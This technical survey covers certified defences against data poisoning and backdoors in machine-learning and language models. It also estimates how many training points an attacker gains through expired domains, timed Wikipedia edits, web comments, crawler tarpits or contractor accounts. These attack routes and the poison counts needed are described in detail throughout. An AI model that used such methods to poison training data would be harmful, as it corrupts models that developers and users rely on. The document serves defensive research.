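# Counting poisoned training data by point, web domain, contributor or near-duplicate cluster

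## What does a certificate of k poisoned points promise?

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from training data. A *point* is one item of that data, such as an image with its caption, a document, or a prompt with its answer. Developers collect millions of points from the public web and buy others from contractors, and nobody can vouch for every one. *Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does, and a *poisoned point* is one that an attacker has inserted, altered or removed. Some poisoning aims to create a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally on other inputs.

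In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to answer a trigger phrase with gibberish, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

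A certified defence provides a *certificate of k*, which is a proof that one given prediction stays the same under any tampering with at most k training points. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the data, the training method and the defence, and crafts the points as effectively as possible. Many other defences try to find and remove the poisoned points, or train in a way that reduces their effect. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2021) describes how strong attackers adapt to such defences and often break them.

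The proof applies to one prediction at a time, so the same classifier may have a certificate of 40 for one photograph and 0 for the next. A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right, since a wrong prediction can be just as stable. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy* at k, which is the share of test items that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least k.

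Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure the attacker's budget by the *symmetric difference*, the number of points that are in one training set but not in the other. Inserting or deleting an image counts as one. Altering an image or flipping its label counts as two, because the old version leaves the set and a new version enters it. Jia and colleagues instead count an altered point as one. A certificate of 20 in symmetric difference and a certificate of 10 in their count therefore protect against the same ten altered images, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check first how each paper counts changes.

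Developers have only the training set they collected, which may already contain poison, but the guarantee is still useful to them. Suppose a prediction made from the collected data has a certificate of 9, and the attacker tampered with at most nine points. Then the clean data lie within the certified budget of the collected data, so training on the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

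### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi's method was, to their knowledge, the first certified defence against arbitrary insertions and deletions. It is also the easiest to follow, and a lot of later work builds on it. It has three steps.

1. **Hash.** A hash function turns each training point into a whole number. The remainder after division by P decides which of P parts the point joins. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
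2. **Train.** The developer trains P separate models, each on one part and nothing else.
3. **Vote.** All P models classify the new input, and the class with the most votes is the output. In a tie, the class with the smaller number wins.

Write n₁ for the winner's votes and n₂ for a rival's votes. Let t be 1 if that rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not, and pick the rival for which n₂ + t is largest. The theorem is that the prediction stays the same for every training set whose symmetric difference from the present one is at most

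k = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

that is, half the margin, rounded down.

Every inserted or deleted point belongs to exactly one part, so k insertions and deletions affect at most k parts. The models trained on the other parts don't change, so neither do their votes. In the worst case, the model trained on each affected part switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. The winner therefore still wins if its original margin was more than 2k, or exactly 2k if it also wins ties.

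In an invented example with P = 50, a photograph shows a stop sign, which is class 14. Of the 50 models, 32 vote for "stop", 12 for "yield" (class 13) and 6 for other signs. "Yield" would win a tie because it has the smaller class number, so k = ⌊(32 − 12 − 1) / 2⌋ = ⌊9.5⌋ = 9. If nine votes switch from "stop" to "yield", "stop" still leads by 23 to 21. A tenth switch ties them at 22, and "yield" wins. The attacker can use the nine changes to insert nine images, delete nine, or alter four, each of which counts as two changes, and insert one.

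The theorem assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned point reaches a different part. Several points could land in the same part, where together they would threaten only one vote, but an attacker who knows the hash can craft points for whichever parts they like. A hash that sums pixel values is especially easy to manipulate.

The argument requires that each point affect only one part, so the hash may depend only on the point itself. If points were instead assigned to parts in rotation, following their order in the file, an attacker who inserted one point at the top would shift every later point by one place. This would change all P parts, and therefore all P models, leaving no certificate. The same happens if a point's part depends on the size of the training set or on the other points in it.

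Leaks of this kind can also occur in the training code. Levine and Feizi sort the points within each part before training and fix the random seed, so that a part with the same contents always gives the same model. They also corrected a published training recipe that scaled its images with constants computed from the entire training set. With that recipe, one poisoned image would have slightly affected every model through the constants, and the theorem does not allow even a slight effect on models trained on other parts.

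Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The median certificate below is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Data | Training points | Parts (P) | Median certificate | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
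| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |

The headline results thus come from very different numbers of parts. The certificate of over 500 insertions or deletions for MNIST uses 3,000 parts, while those of nine for CIFAR-10 and 20 for traffic signs use 50 each. Even a unanimous vote gives a certificate of only about P/2, so more parts raise the ceiling, but they also leave each model with less to learn from. This does little harm on MNIST, where the vote over 3,000 parts is right 93% of the time even though each model sees about 20 digits and is right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify, going from 50 to 250 parts raises the ceiling from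 25 to 125 but lowers the median certificate from nine to five. This is partly because the median covers all images, including misclassified ones. When only 55.65% are classified correctly before any poisoning, half of all images can have a certificate only if nearly every correct one does, including those decided by a narrow vote.

Nine points out of 50,000 is 0.018% of CIFAR-10, and getting this guarantee lowers accuracy to 70%, far below what one ordinary network trained on all the images reaches. The original method gives weak protection on harder tasks. It looks much stronger against an attacker who can only flip labels, because a variant can then train every model on all the images and restrict only the labels to one part each. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 rises to 392 label flips, at an accuracy of 89%. The general method must never assign images to parts by their rank in a sorted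 list, but this variant can, because an attacker who cannot add or remove images cannot shift the ranks.

Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a new set of poisoned points, up to the full limit, for each test image. An attacker who must use one poisoned training set for all the images may do considerably worse. So if half the images tolerate nine poisoned points, that does not mean that one set of ten would succeed against the other half.

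The other concerns backdoors. A certificate applies to one exact input, and a photograph with a trigger pasted onto it is a different input from the photograph alone. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that the defence still works against backdoors, assuming the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data. Their reasoning holds up because the models vote on the input they receive, including the trigger. If that vote has a certificate of 9 and at most nine points are poisoned, models trained without the poison would have given the same answer to the same photograph with the trigger. A certificate computed beforehand for the photograph without the trigger doesn't provide this protection.

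### Certificates for language models

Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues later improved the vote in *Run-Off Election* (2023) by holding it in two rounds, which gives larger certificates from the same kind of ensemble. The bigger advance was extending certificates from classifiers to models that write text. Ghitu and Wicker did this in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026), using a method they call Targeted Partition Aggregation.

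Generated text is hard to certify for two reasons. First, a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is void if an attacker can change the third. Second, most changes to a text are harmless, but under the original theorem even a change from "You should clean" to "To clean the counter" counts as a successful attack. Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate two properties. *Stability* at a budget of k means that no tampering with k points changes the output. *Validity* means that no such tampering produces an output from a list of harmful ones.

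Stability for a single token follows from Levine and Feizi's theorem, with tokens in place of classes. Validity needs a new count, the smallest number of votes an attacker must change to put a particular token in the lead. The attacker changes the fewest votes by moving them from the leading token to the target. Once the leader drops level with the runner-up, the attacker takes votes from both, and so on down the ranking.

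In an invented example, 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request: 12 for "Sorry", 5 for "I", 2 for "As" and 1 for "Sure". An attacker must switch at least four votes to replace "Sorry" with "I" (9 to 8), so the stability certificate is 3. To get "Sure", the attacker must switch at least six (7 to 6), so the validity certificate against that word is 5. For a longer passage, Ghitu and Wicker certify each token assuming the earlier tokens are fixed, and take the smallest certificate.

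Their largest experiment tested an assistant that calls software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100, fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each, and counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful. The median certificate was 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the training set. The ceiling was about 250, so in the typical case the 500 models were practically unanimous. The assistant picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A reply took 150 seconds when a single graphics processor ran the 500 models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but not the cost.

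The results are weaker where the training data are harder to divide. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preference judgements, used to make models helpful and harmless, into 20 parts. Against one poisoned point, the stable stretch at the start of a reply averaged about six tokens with the ordinary vote. Against nine, it averaged half a token or less. The validity results were better. Against nine poisoned points, the attacker could not force the models to follow a given harmful reply for the first eight or nine tokens, on average.

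Splitting the data probably protects against more poisoning than the proof guarantees. In one test, an existing backdoor attack poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far beyond any certified budget. Splitting the data still cut the attack's success rate in every case tested, for instance from 48.9% to 5.73%.

The budget is still the symmetric difference in training points, counted only in the fine-tuning data. All 500 tool-calling models start as copies of one pretrained model, so a poisoned document in its pretraining text would reach all of them, and voting among them could not outweigh it.

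### Bagging and differential privacy

Bagging, an old technique for combining models, draws random samples from the training set instead of splitting it. Jia and colleagues train, for example, 1,000 models, each on a small sample drawn with replacement, and take a majority vote. The certificate depends on the chance that a sample contains no poison. If an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 MNIST digits and each sample has 100 digits, about 85% of samples are clean. At worst, the models trained on the other 15% all switch their votes from the winner to a rival, which cannot overturn a lead of about 31 percentage points. With these settings, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of test digits as correct against 100 poisoned points. They also proved that no one can improve the bound without assumptions about how the individual models learn. The certificate is statistical because 1,000 models only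 estimate the vote over all possible samples, and at the usual setting its confidence is 99.9%.

Differential privacy was developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It limits the influence of any one record by adding noise during training. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one record, the probability of any set of outcomes under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this as a defence. Suppose the attacker wants to reduce some non-negative quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a model of the attacker's choosing. If δ is zero, k poisoned points cannot push the expected value of that quantity below e^(−kε) times its original value. With ε = 0.1, that floor falls from 90%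 of the original for one point to 37% for ten and under 1% for fifty. The general rule for k records at once is called *group privacy*. In the version given by Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, ε grows to kε and δ grows faster still. On a two-digit version of MNIST, Jia and colleagues found that bagging certified 96.95% of test images against 50 poisoned points, while a differentially private learner certified none. Better privacy accounting has since helped. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, derive certificates for single predictions from the standard private training algorithm, but their method requires training many models to estimate the vote.

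### Other things to count

The usual unit is still the individual training point. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) brings several of these methods into a single mathematical framework. It limits the attacker with four numbers: how many training points may change, how much the content of each may change, how much its label may change, and how much the test input may change.

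A certificate doesn't have to count points. Its *unit* is whatever it counts, and several possible units are kinds of *source*, meaning any origin that one party can control as a whole. A *domain* is a registrable web name, such as example.org, with every page and file under it. A *contributor* is an account or person who supplies points, such as a wiki editor, commenter or annotator. A *near-duplicate cluster* is a group of points that a stated similarity test treats as copies, whoever supplied them. A certificate could also count periods of time, such as the days on which an attacker was active.

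Suppose somebody wants a language model to recommend a worthless medicine. This person writes five short testimonials, makes 24 versions of each by swapping a few words, and posts the 120 results from three accounts on two web forums. A crawler copies both forums into a training set, with each post as one point. The attack then consists of 120 points, three contributors (if each account counts as one), two domains and five near-duplicate clusters (if the similarity test groups versions that differ by a few words). If the versions were exact copies, the number of points would depend on how repeats are counted, because Levine and Feizi define the training set as a mathematical set, in which a repeated item counts once.

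A certificate of nine points doesn't protect against this attack, but a certificate of nine domains, contributors or near-duplicate clusters would. Such certificates are also harder to prove. Tampering with a domain can mean rewriting every post on a forum, so a proof that tolerates nine domains has to hold even if an attacker rewrites every post on nine forums. Whether the voting proofs can count domains or contributors at all is a separate question.

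A good reason to count points is that this requires no record of where the data came from. Deep Partition Aggregation hashes only the content of each point, so it works on a folder of files of unknown origin. Many datasets have no record of origin, and attackers can falsify some of the records that do exist. A certificate in points also requires no assumptions about who the attacker is. Whether the changes come from one person with a hundred accounts, a hundred people with one account each, a dishonest annotator or a hacked server, the prediction stays the same if at most k points change. Anyone who counts domains or accounts has to estimate how many one attacker can control, and that estimate may be wrong.

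The success of an attack also seems to depend on the number of poisoned points. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents did about the same damage to the largest models as to the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. These thresholds describe particular attacks on single models, and a cleverer attack might need fewer points, which is why a proof is needed. Still, they suggest that an absolute number of points is a more sensible budget than a percentage of the data.

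The count does not reflect how much the attacker pays for each point, which varies enormously. Somebody who buys an expired domain may get thousands of images in one purchase.

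## How many training points does one domain, edit or account control?

The number depends on how the developer gathers the data and at which stage one counts. Suppose an attacker controls a million web pages, a crawler copies a thousand of them, and the developer's filters keep ten. Only those ten are training points, so only they count against a certificate. The published measurements were taken at different stages of this process, so comparing them requires some arithmetic.

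### Expired domains

Some image datasets are published as a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. The list is fixed, but the owner of a domain controls what its addresses return. If the owner lets the domain expire, somebody else can register it and serve different images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named this *split-view poisoning* because the maintainer and the later user see different images at the same address. They measured how much of the main datasets an attacker could take over.

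They counted a domain as expired if four lookups, made from two data centres on two dates in 2022, all failed to find it. They counted it as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then calculated the share of each dataset that an attacker with $1,000 could control by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. The last column below gives that share, which is a minimum, multiplied by the size of the dataset.

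| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
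| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 600 |

Percentages are misleading here because certificates are stated in numbers of images. $1,000 buys control of nearly 400 times as many images in LAION-2B-en as in FaceScrub, even though FaceScrub looks far more exposed by percentage.

For at most $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many domains that would take, but at $10 to $12 a year, an ordinary price for a .com name, $60 buys five or six. Each would supply around 7,000 or 8,000 images on average. These are the domains on the list with the most images per dollar. LAION-400M draws on 5.6 million domains, so the average domain supplies only about 73 images.

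Buying expired domains yields fewer images in smaller datasets. For each dataset, the researchers bought six expired domains, the three for sale with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests they received. In a month, 64 internet addresses that seemed to be downloading all of CC-3M requested 28,000 images from the six domains, or about 440 per address.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. The researchers still logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead of images. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack on CC-3M or LAION-400M, and found none.

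To test the effect of such images, they trained an image-text matching model on a private copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten target labels and one unrelated picture for each. For each label, they took 1,000 existing captions that mentioned it and replaced the original images with the chosen picture. The model then misclassified the picture as intended in six of the ten cases. Nine of ten similar attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as explicit also succeeded. A thousand images is 0.00025% of the dataset, and about a fortieth of the number an attacker could control by buying $60 worth of domains. But an attacker can't change the captions, so only images whose captions fit the target are useful. To find enough suitable captions for all ten labels, the researchers allowed themselves $1,000 worth of domains.

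How a certificate would count the 1,000 images depends on which dataset is considered clean. If it is the one the maintainer originally saw, the attacker has altered 1,000 points, which is a symmetric difference of 2,000. But the domains had expired, so without the attacker the download would have skipped those addresses. Compared with what the developer would otherwise have trained on, the attacker has inserted 1,000 points, a symmetric difference of 1,000. This comparison is more relevant because a developer wants to know what the model would have done without the attack.

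Dataset maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image. The download tool then discards any image that doesn't match its hash, so buying a domain gives an attacker no poisoned points in the data of anyone who uses the check. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of the larger LAION-5B (LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang). The researchers also added the check as an option in the most popular download tool.

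However, the hash check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The maintainers of LAION-400M therefore made the hashes optional, and three datasets released after the paper's first version had none. The prices and shares above date from 2022 and 2023. Older lists had more expired domains than newer ones, so any list that people still download without the check has probably become more exposed since then.

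### Edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape the live site, so developers train on its official snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is still there when the snapshot software copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The software copied articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to come just before the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of such edits to English Wikipedia would survive until the copy. They made no edits themselves, and based the estimate on the error in their predictions of when each article would be copied and on how long editors had taken to undo changes between January 2021 and June 2022.

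The 6.5% figure is the chance that a single edit survives into the snapshot, averaged over all articles, not the share of Wikipedia that one attacker could poison. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopaedia, an attacker would have to edit every one of its more than six million articles while the snapshot was running, which took less than a day. Carlini and colleagues expect that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would prevent editing on that scale. On average, one edit yields 0.065 poisoned articles, so an attacker would need about 3,850 edits, each to a different article, to poison 250.

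The estimate may be too high because the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight. A real attacker could not do that, though they think one with more historical data would come close. The estimate may also be too low because they assumed only one attempt per article, took the pessimistic end of their uncertainty about the copying times, and measured how long edits last using only edits that somebody eventually undid. A false statement subtle enough to escape notice would be more likely to get into the snapshot than ordinary vandalism.

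Some other language editions of Wikipedia are more exposed. Estimates for the other editions examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tend to be more vulnerable because the software copies them faster, which makes it easier to predict when a page will be copied.

Carlini and colleagues recommended two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of them would be safe from a malicious edit that editors undo after 2.5 hours, the average delay at the time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so this would remove most of the vandalism that now enters snapshots. Both changes would lower the number of training points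 each edit controls, but an attacker with several accounts could offset part of that reduction by repeating edits that moderators had undone.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let visitors write on pages they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment would end up in a language model's training data (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). They started from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages and supplies most of the text in many open training sets. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities.

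1. **The page has comments.** They scanned 181,857 pages from one crawl and found a comment system on 3.4%.
2. **The comment survives text extraction.** Developers strip menus and other clutter from each page before training. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own in saved copies of pages, 71.9% of the new comments came through.
3. **The page survives filtering.** They ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. General rules on length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. Together that is 5.5%.

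The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set.

That number overstates the work, because it includes pages with no comment section. A posted comment has a chance of 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, of reaching the training set, so 250 poisoned documents take about 6,300 comments. Whether a page passes the filters depends mostly on the rest of the page, which somebody else wrote. The poison makes little difference. Pages with their natural comments survived 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned ones.

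Other parts of the estimate are too favourable to the attacker. The 3.4% includes every page with a recognisable comment system, whether or not strangers can post there without an account, and moderators and spam filters would remove many comments. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler returns after the comment appears. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a blog post that its crawler visits pages less and less often if they rarely change, so a comment on a quiet old page might wait a long time to be collected. Other developers also use different filters.

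Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). The 0.13% is an upper limit that covers all comments everywhere, and no single attacker would get near it. An attacker would have to comment on roughly 74 million of the about 2.2 billion pages in the crawl they sampled.

Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis for automated advertising, which also lets outsiders put content on other people's pages. The adverts load separately from the page, and their content never appeared in the extracted text. An advertising account that reaches millions of readers therefore adds no training points through this route.

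### Sites that generate endless pages

Some website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers try to trap them with *tarpits*, software that serves pages of generated text whose links lead to more generated pages. Most tarpits are meant to waste the crawler's time, but some related tools serve text and code with deliberate mistakes, in the hope of damaging models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked how much of this material gets into training data.

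They found eight addresses that people on Reddit had disclosed as serving generated pages. They then searched Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 and read the archived pages to confirm what they contained. Three of the addresses had generated pages in the archive, with 564 distinct documents between them. All three belonged to the developers of the tools. The other five had none; one blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another mostly returned "too many requests" messages.

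| Address | Copies archived | Distinct documents | Share that survives FineWeb's filters | Documents left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | 511 | 495 | 3.0% | about 15 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 | 69.1% | 38 |
| Poison Fountain, a feed of faulty text and code | 14 | 14 | too few to estimate | – |

FineWeb is a public training set made by filtering Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues ran the archived pages through a reproduction of its filters, and the last column multiplies the share of pages that passed by the number of distinct documents. The blogger's tarpit had a ninth as many documents in the archive as Nepenthes but would supply more than twice as many training points, because its pages resemble ordinary articles and a larger share of them pass the filters. It reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses, so its 179 copies contain only 55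 distinct documents. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the tarpit's page format and varied one feature at a time, such as punctuation or paragraph length, the share that passed ranged from zero to 92%.

They also searched FineWeb itself for the pages. The published version ends in June 2025, before the crawls in the table, but Common Crawl had already archived 53 Nepenthes pages by then. The two crawls they scanned held 36 of those pages, and one of the 36 had made it into FineWeb, which fits the 3% survival rate well. One page among more than 443 million documents is harmless, but it shows that a crawler trap can put a point into a real training set without access to the developer's systems.

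A generator can probably get more than the 564 documents crawled. Common Crawl held 4,353 distinct documents from two more hosts, which belong to the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine. Zhang and colleagues left these out of their total because nobody on Reddit had disclosed the hosts.

AI companies' own crawlers can take far more from one site. Silvers (2026) built a website for a fictitious company, with practically unlimited generated pages, and did not block crawlers. *Feeding the Crawlers*, presented at an internet-engineering meeting, reports that in five months the site answered a billion requests and served pages at 969 million different addresses. Alibaba's crawler for its Qwen models made 248 million of the requests, OpenAI's GPTBot 151 million, and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million.

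These figures count downloads, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the pages became training points. The pages draw on a stock of pre-written passages, so they probably resemble one another closely, and a developer who removes near-duplicates might keep very few. Still, 250 pages is one in 600,000 of those GPTBot requested, so a filter would have to be extremely good to reliably let through fewer than that.

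### Limits on what a crawler takes from one site

Common Crawl collected a few hundred documents from a site with endless pages, while GPTBot received 151 million responses from it. Part of the difference comes from limits that Common Crawl sets. Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel described these limits on the archive's mailing list, in a reply to Thrush (2022) in the thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*.

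Common Crawl limits the number of addresses from each site at two stages. It first caps how many go into its database, because it could never fetch all the pages of a large site. Later, when it draws up the list of pages to fetch, it ranks each site's addresses by a score and skips those beyond another cap. This second stage has caps for both the *host* (a full name such as blog.example.org) and the whole domain, so an attacker can't escape them just by adding subdomains. Adding subdomains may work on other crawlers. Silvers noticed that subdomains seemed to increase the traffic from some of them, and suspects that they treat each subdomain as a separate website.

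Nagel gave no numbers because the cap on the database varies with a site's *harmonic centrality*, which is high when many other sites link to it directly or through a short chain of links. Two domains that cost the same to register may therefore yield very different numbers of points, and an obscure new one may yield none. According to *New to Common Crawl*, an older thread on the same mailing list, low-ranking domains have only a small chance of inclusion, and the archive excludes about 350,000 known spam domains.

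The caps are evidently very high for well-connected domains. In the crawl that Graf and colleagues sampled, more than a hundred domains had over 200,000 pages each by Common Crawl's own count. Wikipedia.org had 4.3 million. One domain reached 97,000 pages on a single host. The largest domain, blogspot.com, had 19.4 million pages spread over about 244,000 hosts, an average of 79 per host. Most of those hosts were presumably separate blogs. Taking over one such blog and taking over the company's servers each count as compromising one domain, but the first gives an attacker dozens of points and the second gives millions.

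The caps hardly matter for most small sites. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) examined 5.7 million hosts and found that, on most of them, Common Crawl had already fetched nearly all the addresses it knew of. Ostendorff also found almost no relationship between how thoroughly Common Crawl crawled a host and how many good pages the host had. So the caps limit how many pages a bad site can contribute, but they don't direct the crawler towards better sites.

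Ostendorff also found that, across ten classifiers that developers use to select training text, roughly half of the variation in page scores was between hosts. Pages from the same host therefore tend to pass or fail together. If filters keep 5% of pages overall, an attacker with 1,000 pages on one site may well have close to zero survive, or may have several hundred, rather than about 50, as the contrast between Nepenthes and the blogger's tarpit suggests. The average pass rate is therefore not a reliable guide to how many points one domain could control in the worst case.

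The figures above are for single crawls, but developers often combine many. Common Crawl revisits unchanged pages less often, so a later crawl can use its limit for a site on new pages. The combined total from one domain can therefore be much larger than the number in any single crawl.

### How many acts of control make 250 documents?

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is a convenient yardstick if one keeps in mind how they got it. They trained 72 models in four sizes, varied the amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed these documents straight into the training data, so the documents did not have to be collected by a crawler or get past a filter.

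| Act of control | Points per act | Acts for 250 points | Still missing from the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying a well-stocked expired domain in LAION-400M, with no hash check | about 7,000 images | 1 | image filters |
| One well-timed edit to English Wikipedia | 0.065 articles | about 3,850 | text filters, account bans |
| One comment on a page that has comments | 0.04 documents | about 6,300 | moderation, the crawler's return |
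| Running a tarpit like Nepenthes for six months | about 15 documents | about 17 sites | resemblance between sites |
| Running a tarpit like the blogger's for six months | 38 documents | about 7 sites | resemblance between sites |

The first row needs a different comparison because Souly and colleagues worked with text. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images for each target, and one good domain would also supply that many if enough of its captions happened to fit the target.

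The rows for edits and comments probably make it look too easy to match the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Much of each document was poison, and together they came to 420,000 tokens, whereas the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words on pages of other people's text. Graf and colleagues' own training runs give a better idea of what comments can do. They trained models on texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of all tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%.

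That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the dose was about 520,000 tokens, close to the total in Souly and colleagues' experiment. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the training set. Each comment has a 4% chance of being included, so an attacker would have to post around 260,000. The effect also mostly disappeared after ordinary instruction tuning, which left the poisoned model only 2.3 percentage points above the clean one. Commenting therefore gives an attacker much less control than a count of poisoned documents suggests, at least for changing a model's opinions.

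Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the false claims in their opinion attacks survived. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. So 250 documents of the kind they tested might fail against a developer who rewrites the data or continues training on clean text for long enough.

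Accounts that supply fine-tuning data, such as those of paid contractors, submit it directly rather than through a crawler. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment with fine-tuning, training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how feasible it is to infiltrate such work than about poisoning the web.

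A contractor who writes 40 answers a day, an invented but modest rate, would supply 250 points within seven working days and about 10,000 in a year. The developer could limit that contractor to, say, 100 points by spreading the work over many people and capping the number of answers it accepts from each. A developer that hires contractors can know exactly how many points came from each account, unlike a company that trains on comments from the open web.

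## What does a per-point certificate charge for many points from one source?

One hijacked domain, contractor or tarpit can put 250 points into a training set. A certificate that covers up to 100 poisoned points does not, as stated, protect against such a source. The proofs behind some certificates also cover attacks beyond the stated limit. How far they extend depends on whether the 250 points are exact copies of one text, near-duplicates that differ by a few words, or unrelated texts.

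### Partition aggregation counts parts

*Partition aggregation* is the general name for defences like Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation. Their proof uses the number of poisoned points in only one step, which shows that k insertions and deletions change at most k parts. After that, it uses only the number of changed parts.

A certificate of k therefore holds against any tampering that changes at most k parts, however many points the attacker uses. Levine and Feizi state their theorem only for points, but this stronger version follows directly from their proof.

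Extra points in the same part gain the attacker nothing, because the proof already assumes that one is enough to control that part's vote.

Exact copies have the same hash, so they all go into the same part. An attacker who inserts 250 copies of a document, or a million, can therefore change only one vote, and a certificate of 1 is enough to cover the attack.

Levine and Feizi define the training data as a mathematical set, which gives nearly the same answer because 250 copies of a new document count as one inserted point. That definition is risky if the training code keeps the repeats. Suppose an attacker adds 249 copies of an article already in the clean data. The set doesn't change, so the attack counts as zero, but a model trained on all 250 copies may well behave differently. Counting parts correctly gives one.

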